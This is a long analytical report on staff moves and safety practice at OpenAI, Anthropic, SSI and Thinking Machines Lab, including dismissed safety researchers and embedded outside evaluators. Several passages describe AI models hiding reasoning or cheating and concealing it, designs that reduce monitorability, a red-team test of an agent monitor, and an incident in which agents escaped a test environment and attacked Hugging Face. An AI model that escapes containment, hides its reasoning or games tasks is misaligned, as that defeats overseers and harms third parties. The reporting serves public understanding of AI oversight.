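OpenAI put John Schulman, one of its co-founders, in charge of alignment research after Leike left, but he moved to Anthropic less than three months later, in August 2024. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and he denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research. After about six months, he left Anthropic for Murati's new company, Thinking Machines Lab.

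The clearest public result of Schulman's time at Anthropic is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, who included Schulman and two others from OpenAI, Leike and Jonathan Uesato. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer might hope to catch a dangerous model by reading it. The researchers slipped hints into questions to test whether models would mention using them. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did so about 39% of the time. The paper had fifteen authors, so it is unclear from the paper how much Schulman contributed. Anthropic had started this line of work before he arrived and continued it after he left.

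### What remained at OpenAI

OpenAI closed three teams between 2024 and 2026 whose main purpose was to keep the company to its long-term aims.

| Team | Task | Closed | What happened to its staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI systems smarter than people | May 2024 | OpenAI moved about 25 people to other teams, and several later left |
| AGI Readiness | Preparing OpenAI and the world for AGI | Late 2024 | About half left the company |
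| Mission Alignment | Explaining OpenAI's mission to its staff and the public | February 2026 | OpenAI moved them to other work |

Campbell belonged to the AGI Readiness team, whose research included the danger that a few companies would control most of the world's AI. Piedmont Exedra reported that OpenAI let the team's members look for other jobs inside the company, but that she saw none in which she could do the work she wanted. Her testimony is the best public evidence that a line of safety research stopped. A method for training models may survive a reorganisation because other teams can use it, but few product teams need research on whether their employer is becoming too powerful.

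The Mission Alignment team did less research, so OpenAI probably lost fewer safety methods by closing it. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, who had challenged Musk in 2018 over racing to AGI, became the company's "chief futurist". The title suggests that he is free to think about the future but has little power over upcoming releases.

OpenAI has responded to complaints about these closures by saying that safety work belongs in every part of the company. It said in 2024 that it was moving Superalignment's researchers into its wider research division. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company needed a "very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing, and "harmony of safety and capabilities". According to Kahn, this meant emphasizing tests of models under development much more than theories about how to make future ones safe.

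Some safety experts outside OpenAI thought that spreading its safety staff across the company might be an improvement. They told The Information, for its article *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, that a separate safety team can create hostility between its members and everyone else. Google's Ethical AI team had found that sitting near a product's engineers could matter more than having a separate budget. But spreading people out also makes it harder to see how much safety work a company does, and harder for the people doing it to object together.

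OpenAI's papers give its argument some support. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao had worked on the weak-to-strong paper and stayed. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), they and their colleagues used an older model, GPT-4o, to read the reasoning of a more capable one. GPT-4o caught the stronger model cheating on programming tasks, often because the stronger model had written down its plan to cheat. When the researchers trained the stronger model not to have such thoughts, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The work addressed the problem Superalignment had set out to solve, using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one, and was directly useful to other developers.

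Papers from the summer of 2024 are worse evidence of whether the work continued, because experiments a team finished before it closed can be published months later. That June, OpenAI published one paper on finding meaningful features inside GPT-4 and another on training a model to criticise code. Leike co-wrote both papers but had left OpenAI before they were published.

OpenAI also added to its formal oversight in May 2024 by creating a safety and security committee. Its first members were Altman and three other directors, so Altman was helping to supervise his own decisions. He left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who had joined the board in August, became its chair, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a release. Formally, this power resembles the veto that Amodei's group had wanted in 2020, though it belongs to directors rather than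 safety researchers. It is stronger than a promise of computing power, but the directors still depend on staff to tell them when something is wrong.

When *The New Yorker* asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." OpenAI was probably doing some of this research, since Baker's paper deals with part of the problem, but the reply may have been accurate about the organisation, which no longer had a team named for and dedicated to that work. TechCrunch reported in May 2026 that the company published safety tests and a safety framework but declined to comment on its current approach to aligning AGI.

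In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, the post responsible for testing its models for dangerous abilities. Altman said the appointment would help him "sleep better tonight". Anthropic had already gained much of OpenAI's alignment staff, and this hire brought some of Anthropic's experience of safety testing to OpenAI. OpenAI's own rules require Scandinaro's team to do its work before a model can be released, which gives him a firmer claim on the company's attention than Leike had with research that might take four years to produce results.

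## Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati supplied much of the evidence that OpenAI's board used against Sam Altman in November 2023. Both left OpenAI within months of each other in 2024. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, and each raised at least $2 billion before releasing a product. Their companies are therefore a good test of whether people who leave can keep a team together and stick to its purpose.

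| | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | June 2024 | February 2025 |
| Founders | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | Mira Murati, John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Luke Metz, Andrew Tulloch |
| Stated aim | To build a safe superintelligence and nothing else | AI that people can understand and customise |
| Legal form | Ordinary for-profit company | Public benefit corporation |
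| Control | Terms not public | Murati's vote reportedly outweighs the rest of the board |
| Money raised | About $8 billion | $2 billion, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia |
| Released by mid-November 2026 | No model, product or paper | A tool for customising models, research on voice interaction, and an open model |

The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh its stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, but only shareholders can sue them for neglecting that purpose. Murati's reported voting power seems inconsistent with her view that governance "should not hinge on one person", which she expressed in an interview covered in Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026). But after the board crisis at OpenAI, she had reason to want firm control of her own company.

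### Sutskever's plan to sell nothing

A superintelligence is an AI system that surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence promised "one goal and one product" and said that its business model would insulate safety from short-term commercial pressure. A company without customers has no launch dates to meet and no sales staff asking for features, so nobody loses revenue when researchers want another six months of testing. SSI did not promise to go slowly, however. It planned to advance its models' abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Sutskever said he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*

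Sutskever gave another argument for the plan in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever replied that large companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. SSI could spend almost everything on one line of research, and he thought it had enough computing power to show whether his ideas worked.

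The plan frees SSI from pressure from customers but not from investors. At OpenAI's estimated rate of spending, $8 billion would last about a year and a half, so SSI has to spend much less than its rivals or keep persuading investors to wait.

Investors have so far been willing to fund SSI. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* reports that its valuation rose from $5 billion in September 2024 to about $30 billion a few months later. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested again and agreed to provide about ten times as much computing power as SSI had before. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia had seen the company's secret research and praised its progress. This praise is weak evidence of progress because Nvidia sells chips to SSI. Globes' *SSI could be set to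 unveil revolutionary language model* predicts that Nvidia will recover its investment through SSI's purchases. It also reports estimates that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

### Gross's move to Meta

SSI's first chief executive was Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. He left for Meta on 29 June 2025, a year after the company launched. Sutskever replaced him and Levy became president, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*. Sutskever later told Patel that Meta had offered to buy SSI and he had refused, but that Gross had in effect accepted and was the only person from SSI to join Meta.

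Some observers doubted from the start whether Gross shared Sutskever's aim. In a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum discussion titled *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc*, a commenter who had once received a grant from Gross called his thoughts on AI safety "at best unclear". Gross's exit is consistent with that doubt but doesn't confirm it, since people who care about safety also accept large offers.

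Because SSI sold nothing, it could avoid demands from customers, but a rival could still try to hire its staff. Sutskever's refusal to sell the company kept it independent and, if he is right that only Gross went to Meta, also kept almost all of the team together.

### How the plan has changed

In 2024 Sutskever ruled out selling anything on the way to superintelligence. When Patel asked him in November 2025 whether this was still the plan, he answered "Maybe." He was less sure because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because he now saw more value in releasing AI in stages. He argued that most people, including most AI researchers, can't imagine very powerful systems, so somebody has to show them. Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system had become safer because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever replied that he imagined a gradual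 release even under the original plan, and that the open question was what to release first.

This is a serious argument about safety, but OpenAI and Anthropic use much the same argument to justify selling their models, and it would suit any company that had started to want revenue. The order of events supports Sutskever, who described his change of mind eight months before the new Nvidia deal and about nine months before Globes reported pressure from investors. A product also doesn't necessarily help a start-up raise money. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, jokes that investors will judge SSI by its revenue once it has some.

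His behaviour has changed less than his views. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, one of SSI's investors, said the company would launch a language model within days, Globes reported. But by 14 November it had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026).

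Many new AI research companies have yet to release a commercial product. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites *The Economist*'s count of 29 AI laboratories founded in two years, of which fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. Many presumably have nothing ready to sell, and the same may be true of SSI.

### Judging a company that publishes nothing

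Outsiders can't check whether SSI is keeping its central promise, that safety will stay ahead of its models' abilities, though they can confirm that it refused to be sold, has launched no product and lost one founder. The company has not explained how it measures safety or ability, how many people work on safety, or who could stop a dangerous experiment. Selling nothing spares SSI commercial pressure, but it also exempts the company from publishing a safety framework under California's SB 53, which requires one only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

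Staff moves are also hard to follow. SSI had about 20 employees in early 2025 and discouraged them from mentioning it on LinkedIn, JNS reports, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Visiting job candidates had to leave their phones in a box that blocks signals. By August 2026 SSI had more than 50 staff. A safety researcher who joined and resigned between those dates might never have listed the job online.

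Secrecy can serve safety when it keeps rivals from copying a faster way to build powerful AI, but it is harder to justify for a method that makes models safer. If SSI has found such a method, other developers cannot use it, so SSI cannot yet spread better practice the way Anthropic spread safety frameworks.

### Thinking Machines keeps its aim and loses its founders

Thinking Machines has published much more. In October 2025 it launched Tinker, which lets developers customise AI models. On 15 July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weights model, which anyone can download and alter (Wheatley, 2026, in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*). Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion at a time. The company admitted that stronger models existed and recommended Inkling as a base for customisation, according to Folha de Pernambuco's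 *Nova empresa da 'mãe do ChatGPT' lança primeiro modelo de IA; conheça*.

Murati had said that involving more people in AI meant sharing knowledge and tools, and Inkling's release put that into practice. The release is also irreversible, which has both advantages and drawbacks for safety. If someone discovers a dangerous ability in Inkling next year, the company can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

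Four of the six founders have left.

| Founder | Left | Destination | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | Meta | Personal reasons |
| Barret Zoph | January 2026 | OpenAI | Disputed |
| Luke Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI | Part of the same dispute |
| Lilian Weng | Summer 2026 | OpenAI, as reported in August | Health, and a wish for a more focused job |

Press reports differ on how many founders left because they define founders differently. Observer's count for Meta alone is five "founding members", including the engineer Joshua Gross. Observer also says Meta started recruiting aggressively after Murati rejected a $1 billion takeover offer in mid-2025. That price is hard to believe, since investors valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion that July.

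Tulloch decided to leave Meta too, within a year and despite a package reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion, according to Ynetnews' *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears*. The article mentions speculation that he would found a company or join Anthropic.

### The disputed exits of January 2026

On 14 January Murati announced that the company had "parted ways" with Zoph, its chief technology officer, and that Soumith Chintala, who had come from Meta, would replace him. About an hour later Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, welcomed back Zoph, Metz and a third researcher, Sam Schoenholz. She said OpenAI had been working on the hires for several weeks.

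A source told WIRED that the leaders of Thinking Machines had lost trust in Zoph over serious misconduct. WIRED also reported, but could not verify, an allegation that he had shared confidential information with competitors. Simo told her staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, that Murati had fired him on the Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns about him. *The Wall Street Journal* described a disagreement over the company's direction, which the three men had raised with Murati shortly before they left.

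Simo's dates suggest that Zoph was already leaving when Murati dismissed him, but they don't establish why he left. Thinking Machines had an interest in presenting the loss of its technology chief as its own decision, while OpenAI had just hired him and was unlikely to endorse accusations against him. If the *Journal*'s account is right, Thinking Machines had a governance dispute less than a year after its launch. Murati's reported voting power would then have let her prevail in the dispute, but it would not have let her stop the others from leaving.

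### Why people go back

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that leading researchers care about computing power and the freedom to choose their technical approach as well as money. Computing power could help explain the January exits, because Thinking Machines did not announce its partnership with Nvidia until March. It agreed then to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems, due for delivery in the second half of the year (tportal's *Nvidia uložila u startup Mire Murati, morat će kupovati čipove od njih*). But Weng left just as those systems were due to arrive, and xAI lost all eleven of Musk's co-founders even though it had one of the world's largest AI supercomputers.

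Money is the most obvious explanation for the moves to Meta. It explains the returns to OpenAI less well, because founders who leave early usually forfeit unvested shares, and Thinking Machines was valued at $12 billion. The returning founders may have doubted that the valuation would last. They may also have wanted OpenAI shares before it went public, which Axios says attracts researchers in general.

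Weng said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health. Within days The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI. The move is consistent with her explanation, because a researcher there does not have to raise money or manage a company in crisis. But the purpose of Thinking Machines was not enough to keep her. Murati had said she wanted systems that were "not just autonomously advancing and leaving civilization behind", and Weng was reportedly going to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. She may intend to make self-improving AI safer, as she had been a vice president at OpenAI with responsibility for safety, among other things.

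That purpose may have been too broad to keep anyone at the company. Many AI companies say they want people to understand and customise their products, so someone who believes in that aim can also pursue it at OpenAI. Someone who had resigned because they thought OpenAI was reckless would find it harder to return. Zoph left OpenAI on the same day as Murati in September 2024 and called it a personal decision, so his return is weak evidence of whether people who leave over safety or control later change their minds.

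Returning to a former employer is also easier than founding a company. In Klepper and Thompson's model, a dissatisfied manager stays until the disagreement outweighs the cost of founding a company. Someone with an open offer from a former employer avoids that cost and already knows her new colleagues, so a much smaller disagreement can be enough to make her leave.

### The comparison with Anthropic

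All seven of the people Anthropic calls its founders were still there in early 2026, five years after they started it. Four of the six founders of Murati's Thinking Machines left. The difference looks too large to be luck. If the four departures had been random among the two companies' 13 founders, the probability that all of them would be from Thinking Machines would be 15 in 715, or about 2%.

The calculation is misleading because it assumes that each founder decided independently. Zoph and Metz left together, and quarrels, takeover offers and bad news affect everyone in a company at once. Treating each company as a single observation is more accurate, but it leaves only three observations to test at least five explanations.

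Anthropic's founders had a definite shared purpose and had spent months planning their exit together. But they also started in 2021, before Meta was offering researchers fortunes to move, and their company became one of the most valuable in the industry. That success may be as much a cause of the team staying together as a result of it. SSI has a narrower purpose than Anthropic or Thinking Machines, yet one of its three founders, Gross, left. His exit alone doesn't show that he never really shared that purpose, so SSI still counts against the theory that a shared purpose keeps founders together.

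Anthropic's stock-market listing, which the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* on the day it happened, should provide a better test, because its founders will have much less to lose by leaving once they are free to sell their shares.

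## Safety researchers who left or were dismissed in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lost staff in 2026, though Anthropic kept its founders. Researchers who left OpenAI over safety had usually gone to Anthropic, but by 2026 some of the people most worried about safety no longer wanted to work for any company that builds leading models. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers during an investigation into a leak about how it designs its models.

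### Where people went

In January Andrea Vallone followed Jan Leike from OpenAI to Anthropic and joined his alignment team. At OpenAI she had led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users who show signs of emotional distress, and she said she wanted to continue her research at Anthropic.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February and hoped to study poetry. In a public letter he warned that the world was "in peril" from several crises at once, of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse Anthropic of any particular failure.

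OpenAI lost David Robinson and Zoë Hitzig. Hitzig, an economist, resigned in February as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in *The New York Times* that people had confided their illnesses and beliefs to the chatbot, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them. OpenAI had promised that advertisers would not see conversations or influence answers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow those rules, but she thought the company would have stronger reasons to break them as advertising revenue grew. She held a research fellowship at Harvard, so she did not need a job at another AI company.

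Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team in August for METR, an outside evaluator founded by a former OpenAI researcher. DNA India (2026) reports that he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He fears that companies will use AI to build better AI before anyone knows how to do it safely. At METR he plans to study how models come to misbehave and whether existing safeguards work. He presumably turned down more money than a non-profit could pay, so his choice is better evidence of his priorities than a resignation letter would be.

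Bilal Chughtai, who also worked on safety at DeepMind, announced his resignation on 14 September. He urged companies to slow down and coordinate, and said his next job would be to help more people work on preventing catastrophes. Both men were worried about the whole industry, and neither publicly described a quarrel with Google's managers.

Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in early September, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and was not a safety researcher. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Coxon accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in posts that drew millions of views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within a decade.

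None of these people appears to have founded a rival laboratory. Several of them thought the industry was moving too fast, and a new laboratory would do little to slow it.

### What the dismissed researchers worked on

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. They were especially concerned about the chain of thought, the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should keep this reasoning readable. Their co-authors included Wang and senior researchers from several AI companies.

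In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Much of what is known about the attack comes from notes the agents left behind, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Anthropic's experiments with hidden hints had already shown that such notes are an imperfect record. But researchers who study the inner workings of models have so far produced few practical ways to supervise them.

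A new kind of design called recurrent depth could make the notes less useful. A language model passes information through a stack of layers, then writes one token, which is a word or part of a word. It can work on a problem for longer by writing more tokens, which overseers can read. With recurrent depth, the model also sends information back through some of its layers before writing each token. Suppose a problem needs 6,000 steps in sequence, one per layer. A model with 100 layers would have to write about 60 tokens, but if it went through every layer twice per token, it would need only about 30. Real models are less tidy, but the design can reduce the amount of reasoning that overseers see in the same way.

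OpenAI used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. In its safety documentation, the company acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra's notes. In an independent test, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without notes were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If the other model succeeded 20% of the time, Astra would succeed about 68% of the time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's calculation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Critics worry more about future models, which could loop through their layers many more times.

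The three researchers wanted AI companies to agree with each other to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. These designs seem to make models more capable and cheaper to run, so a company that gave them up alone would risk falling behind. Anthropic had given a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. Pachocki also said he was worried about an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor.

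### How OpenAI dismissed them

The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which Hindustan Times republished from *The Wall Street Journal*. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel that included Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about this second proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

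OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR brought in Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' records. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal.

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. A week later, around the start of October, OpenAI fired the three in separate meetings at 2 p.m.

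Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

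Wang said OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she says she asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they did not. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, told the executive within minutes. OpenAI later told the *Journal* that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks she did wrong.

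On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked OpenAI to let outside evaluators work inside the company as it had promised, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. They also wanted clear rules for those conversations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by thezvi).

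OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. The company said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It agreed that keeping models' reasoning readable required an industry-wide commitment, but proposed no specific rule or date.

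### What remains unproved

OpenAI has not published evidence that any of the three leaked anything, and did not accuse them in its statement of speaking to reporters. All three deny leaking, and Greenblatt specifically denies giving confidential information to *The Information*. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Deleted messages could have hidden a leak, but Korbak says that deleting messages is ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley.

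There is also no proof that OpenAI fired the researchers for their views. All three were outspoken, and Korbak had written publicly, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does," but he added that he was glad the company allowed him to say so. OpenAI had also trusted him to work with METR, which it would be unlikely to do if it already wanted to silence him. The security staff were investigating a real leak and questioned other employees too. It would help to know whether less outspoken colleagues who had used Signal in the same way kept their jobs.

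The two explanations can also overlap. People who negotiate safety rules across the industry have to talk to outsiders, so a strict policy on outside contacts will catch them more often than other staff, even if managers apply it fairly. SB 53 offers them little help because it does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators.

OpenAI has some reason to keep personnel matters private, but it could have told the researchers privately exactly what they had done wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, says the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board, but that he did at least learn which action it objected to. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, but his account is plausible because staff who don't know what the offence was can't be sure of avoiding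 it.

### Secret designs and outside evaluators

A safety researcher needs to know how a model works to judge whether overseers will be able to monitor it. A competitor could use the same information to build a better model, and xAI had claimed its chatbot's design as a trade secret in court. A joint rule against opaque designs makes the problem worse, because somebody has to inspect each company for compliance.

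*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the research organisation GovAI, proposes placing evaluators inside AI companies and giving them access similar to an employee's, so that they could examine secret material without taking it away. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Earlier that month, Amodei and Altman had both promised evaluators this kind of access.

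Evaluators had already worked with both companies, although usually for short periods. In February and March, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions. The Hugging Face investigators had much less time. They began with two days at OpenAI's offices and ended with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted were less reliable than human researchers. (The publication's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

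On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms for METR. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Three of these arrangements illustrate the difference:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
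| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on each request for more access |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but may require narrow redactions | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | No results on internal-only models, and OpenAI may ask for redactions |

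Anthropic's terms come much closer to what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce's complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors may see results that are never published.

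METR's work at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a much broader survey. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer. That may be valuable, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work. He also points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

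The dismissals make the rules on talking to staff especially important. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its evaluators must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If an engineer said that a colleague had switched off a monitor for a month, and OpenAI didn't confirm it, Apollo would have to find proof in the records before publishing the claim, although it could disclose that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

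OpenAI has therefore given staff some of the clearer rules the dismissed researchers asked for, but their form makes it hard to raise a concern privately. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal chat messages, where employees discuss their work.

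The dismissals probably didn't cause these limits. Balesni wrote that evaluators were already haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access during the week he left. All three dismissed researchers think the company has retreated from Altman's promise. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, and they will at least produce public reports that might not otherwise exist.

Anthropic's terms don't give evaluators full independence either. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says both companies first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and Anthropic became more open during negotiations. Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic gives most other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and those on its lowest tier need permission to publish.

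Anthropic also withholds model architecture, which the dismissed researchers thought outsiders most needed to discuss. METR can examine how readable a model's notes are, but it may not learn which part of the design made them harder to read. OpenAI says it may provide source code, which could reveal more about a design, but the published terms for Apollo and Transluce do not mention source code.

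A company may redact a finding for security reasons rather than to hide bad news. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses, and OpenAI redacted some of the findings, possibly because they would have shown attackers what to do. Under the new terms, METR can publicly challenge Anthropic's redactions and Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect Apollo's conclusions, so readers should have some idea of how much is missing.

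On the day OpenAI announced its agreements, California's attorney general sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that its culture put growth ahead of safety. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public information. Unlike an evaluator, the state can ask a judge to order a company to hand over documents. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively and that every major laboratory faces the same problem. No court has tested the allegations.

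### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Over the summer, employees of several leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Wang, who signed while she worked at OpenAI, put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading laboratories, which implies a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. Her guess is too rough to use for comparing companies, and even if it is right, most of those employees did not sign.

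The signatories chose voice over exit, in Hirschman's terms. They kept their jobs and their access to colleagues and managers. A joint letter reduces the risk to each person, since a company can dismiss one critic more easily than a tenth of its staff. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason for her dismissal, and many other people signed, so her dismissal does not show that signing was dangerous.

The companies' leaders endorsed the idea of pacing only after Coxon resigned in September. His resignation drew far more public attention than the letter had, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. But people who stayed in their jobs also contributed. METR had published its report on the Hugging Face attack days before Coxon left, and he told the *Journal* that the report had shaken him. The investigation depended on people who were still at OpenAI,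 including Korbak. Hubinger, who had not resigned, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning, which made it harder to dismiss.

Amodei and Altman both endorsed slowing down, and their companies then admitted more outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also tied its agreements to a voluntary accord it had signed at the White House. The evaluators can report on dangerous models but cannot delay their release. The signatories had asked for slower development, which would require the companies to agree on a pace or governments to impose one.

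## Staff flows and safety practice compared across companies

Jasmine Wang's guess about the "Pacing the Frontier" letter implied that the leading AI laboratories employ at least 14,000 people. Only a few dozen people have publicly explained why they left, and they may not be typical. Counts of staff moves cover many more people and record where they went, but not why.

### SignalFire's retention figures and ratios

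The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. For each company, it calculated the share of people hired at least two years earlier who stayed to the end of their second year. Anthropic kept 80%, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. The Meta figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately. SignalFire left out xAI because the company was too new.

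TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the Anthropic retention figure covers employees hired from 2021 to early 2023. If SignalFire used the same dates for OpenAI, many of the employees it tracked there went through the board crisis, and their two-year tracking periods ended before Meta began making very large job offers in mid-2025.

As a rough baseline, Kim's study of technology firms found that 12% of ordinary hires left within a year. At that rate, 77% would remain after two years, so Anthropic and DeepMind kept about as many people as an ordinary technology employer. OpenAI's figure implies a loss of about 18% a year, far less than the 47% that Kokotajlo estimated for its AGI safety staff over a few months. The gap of two percentage points between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much, since it amounts to three people in a group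 of 150 recruits.
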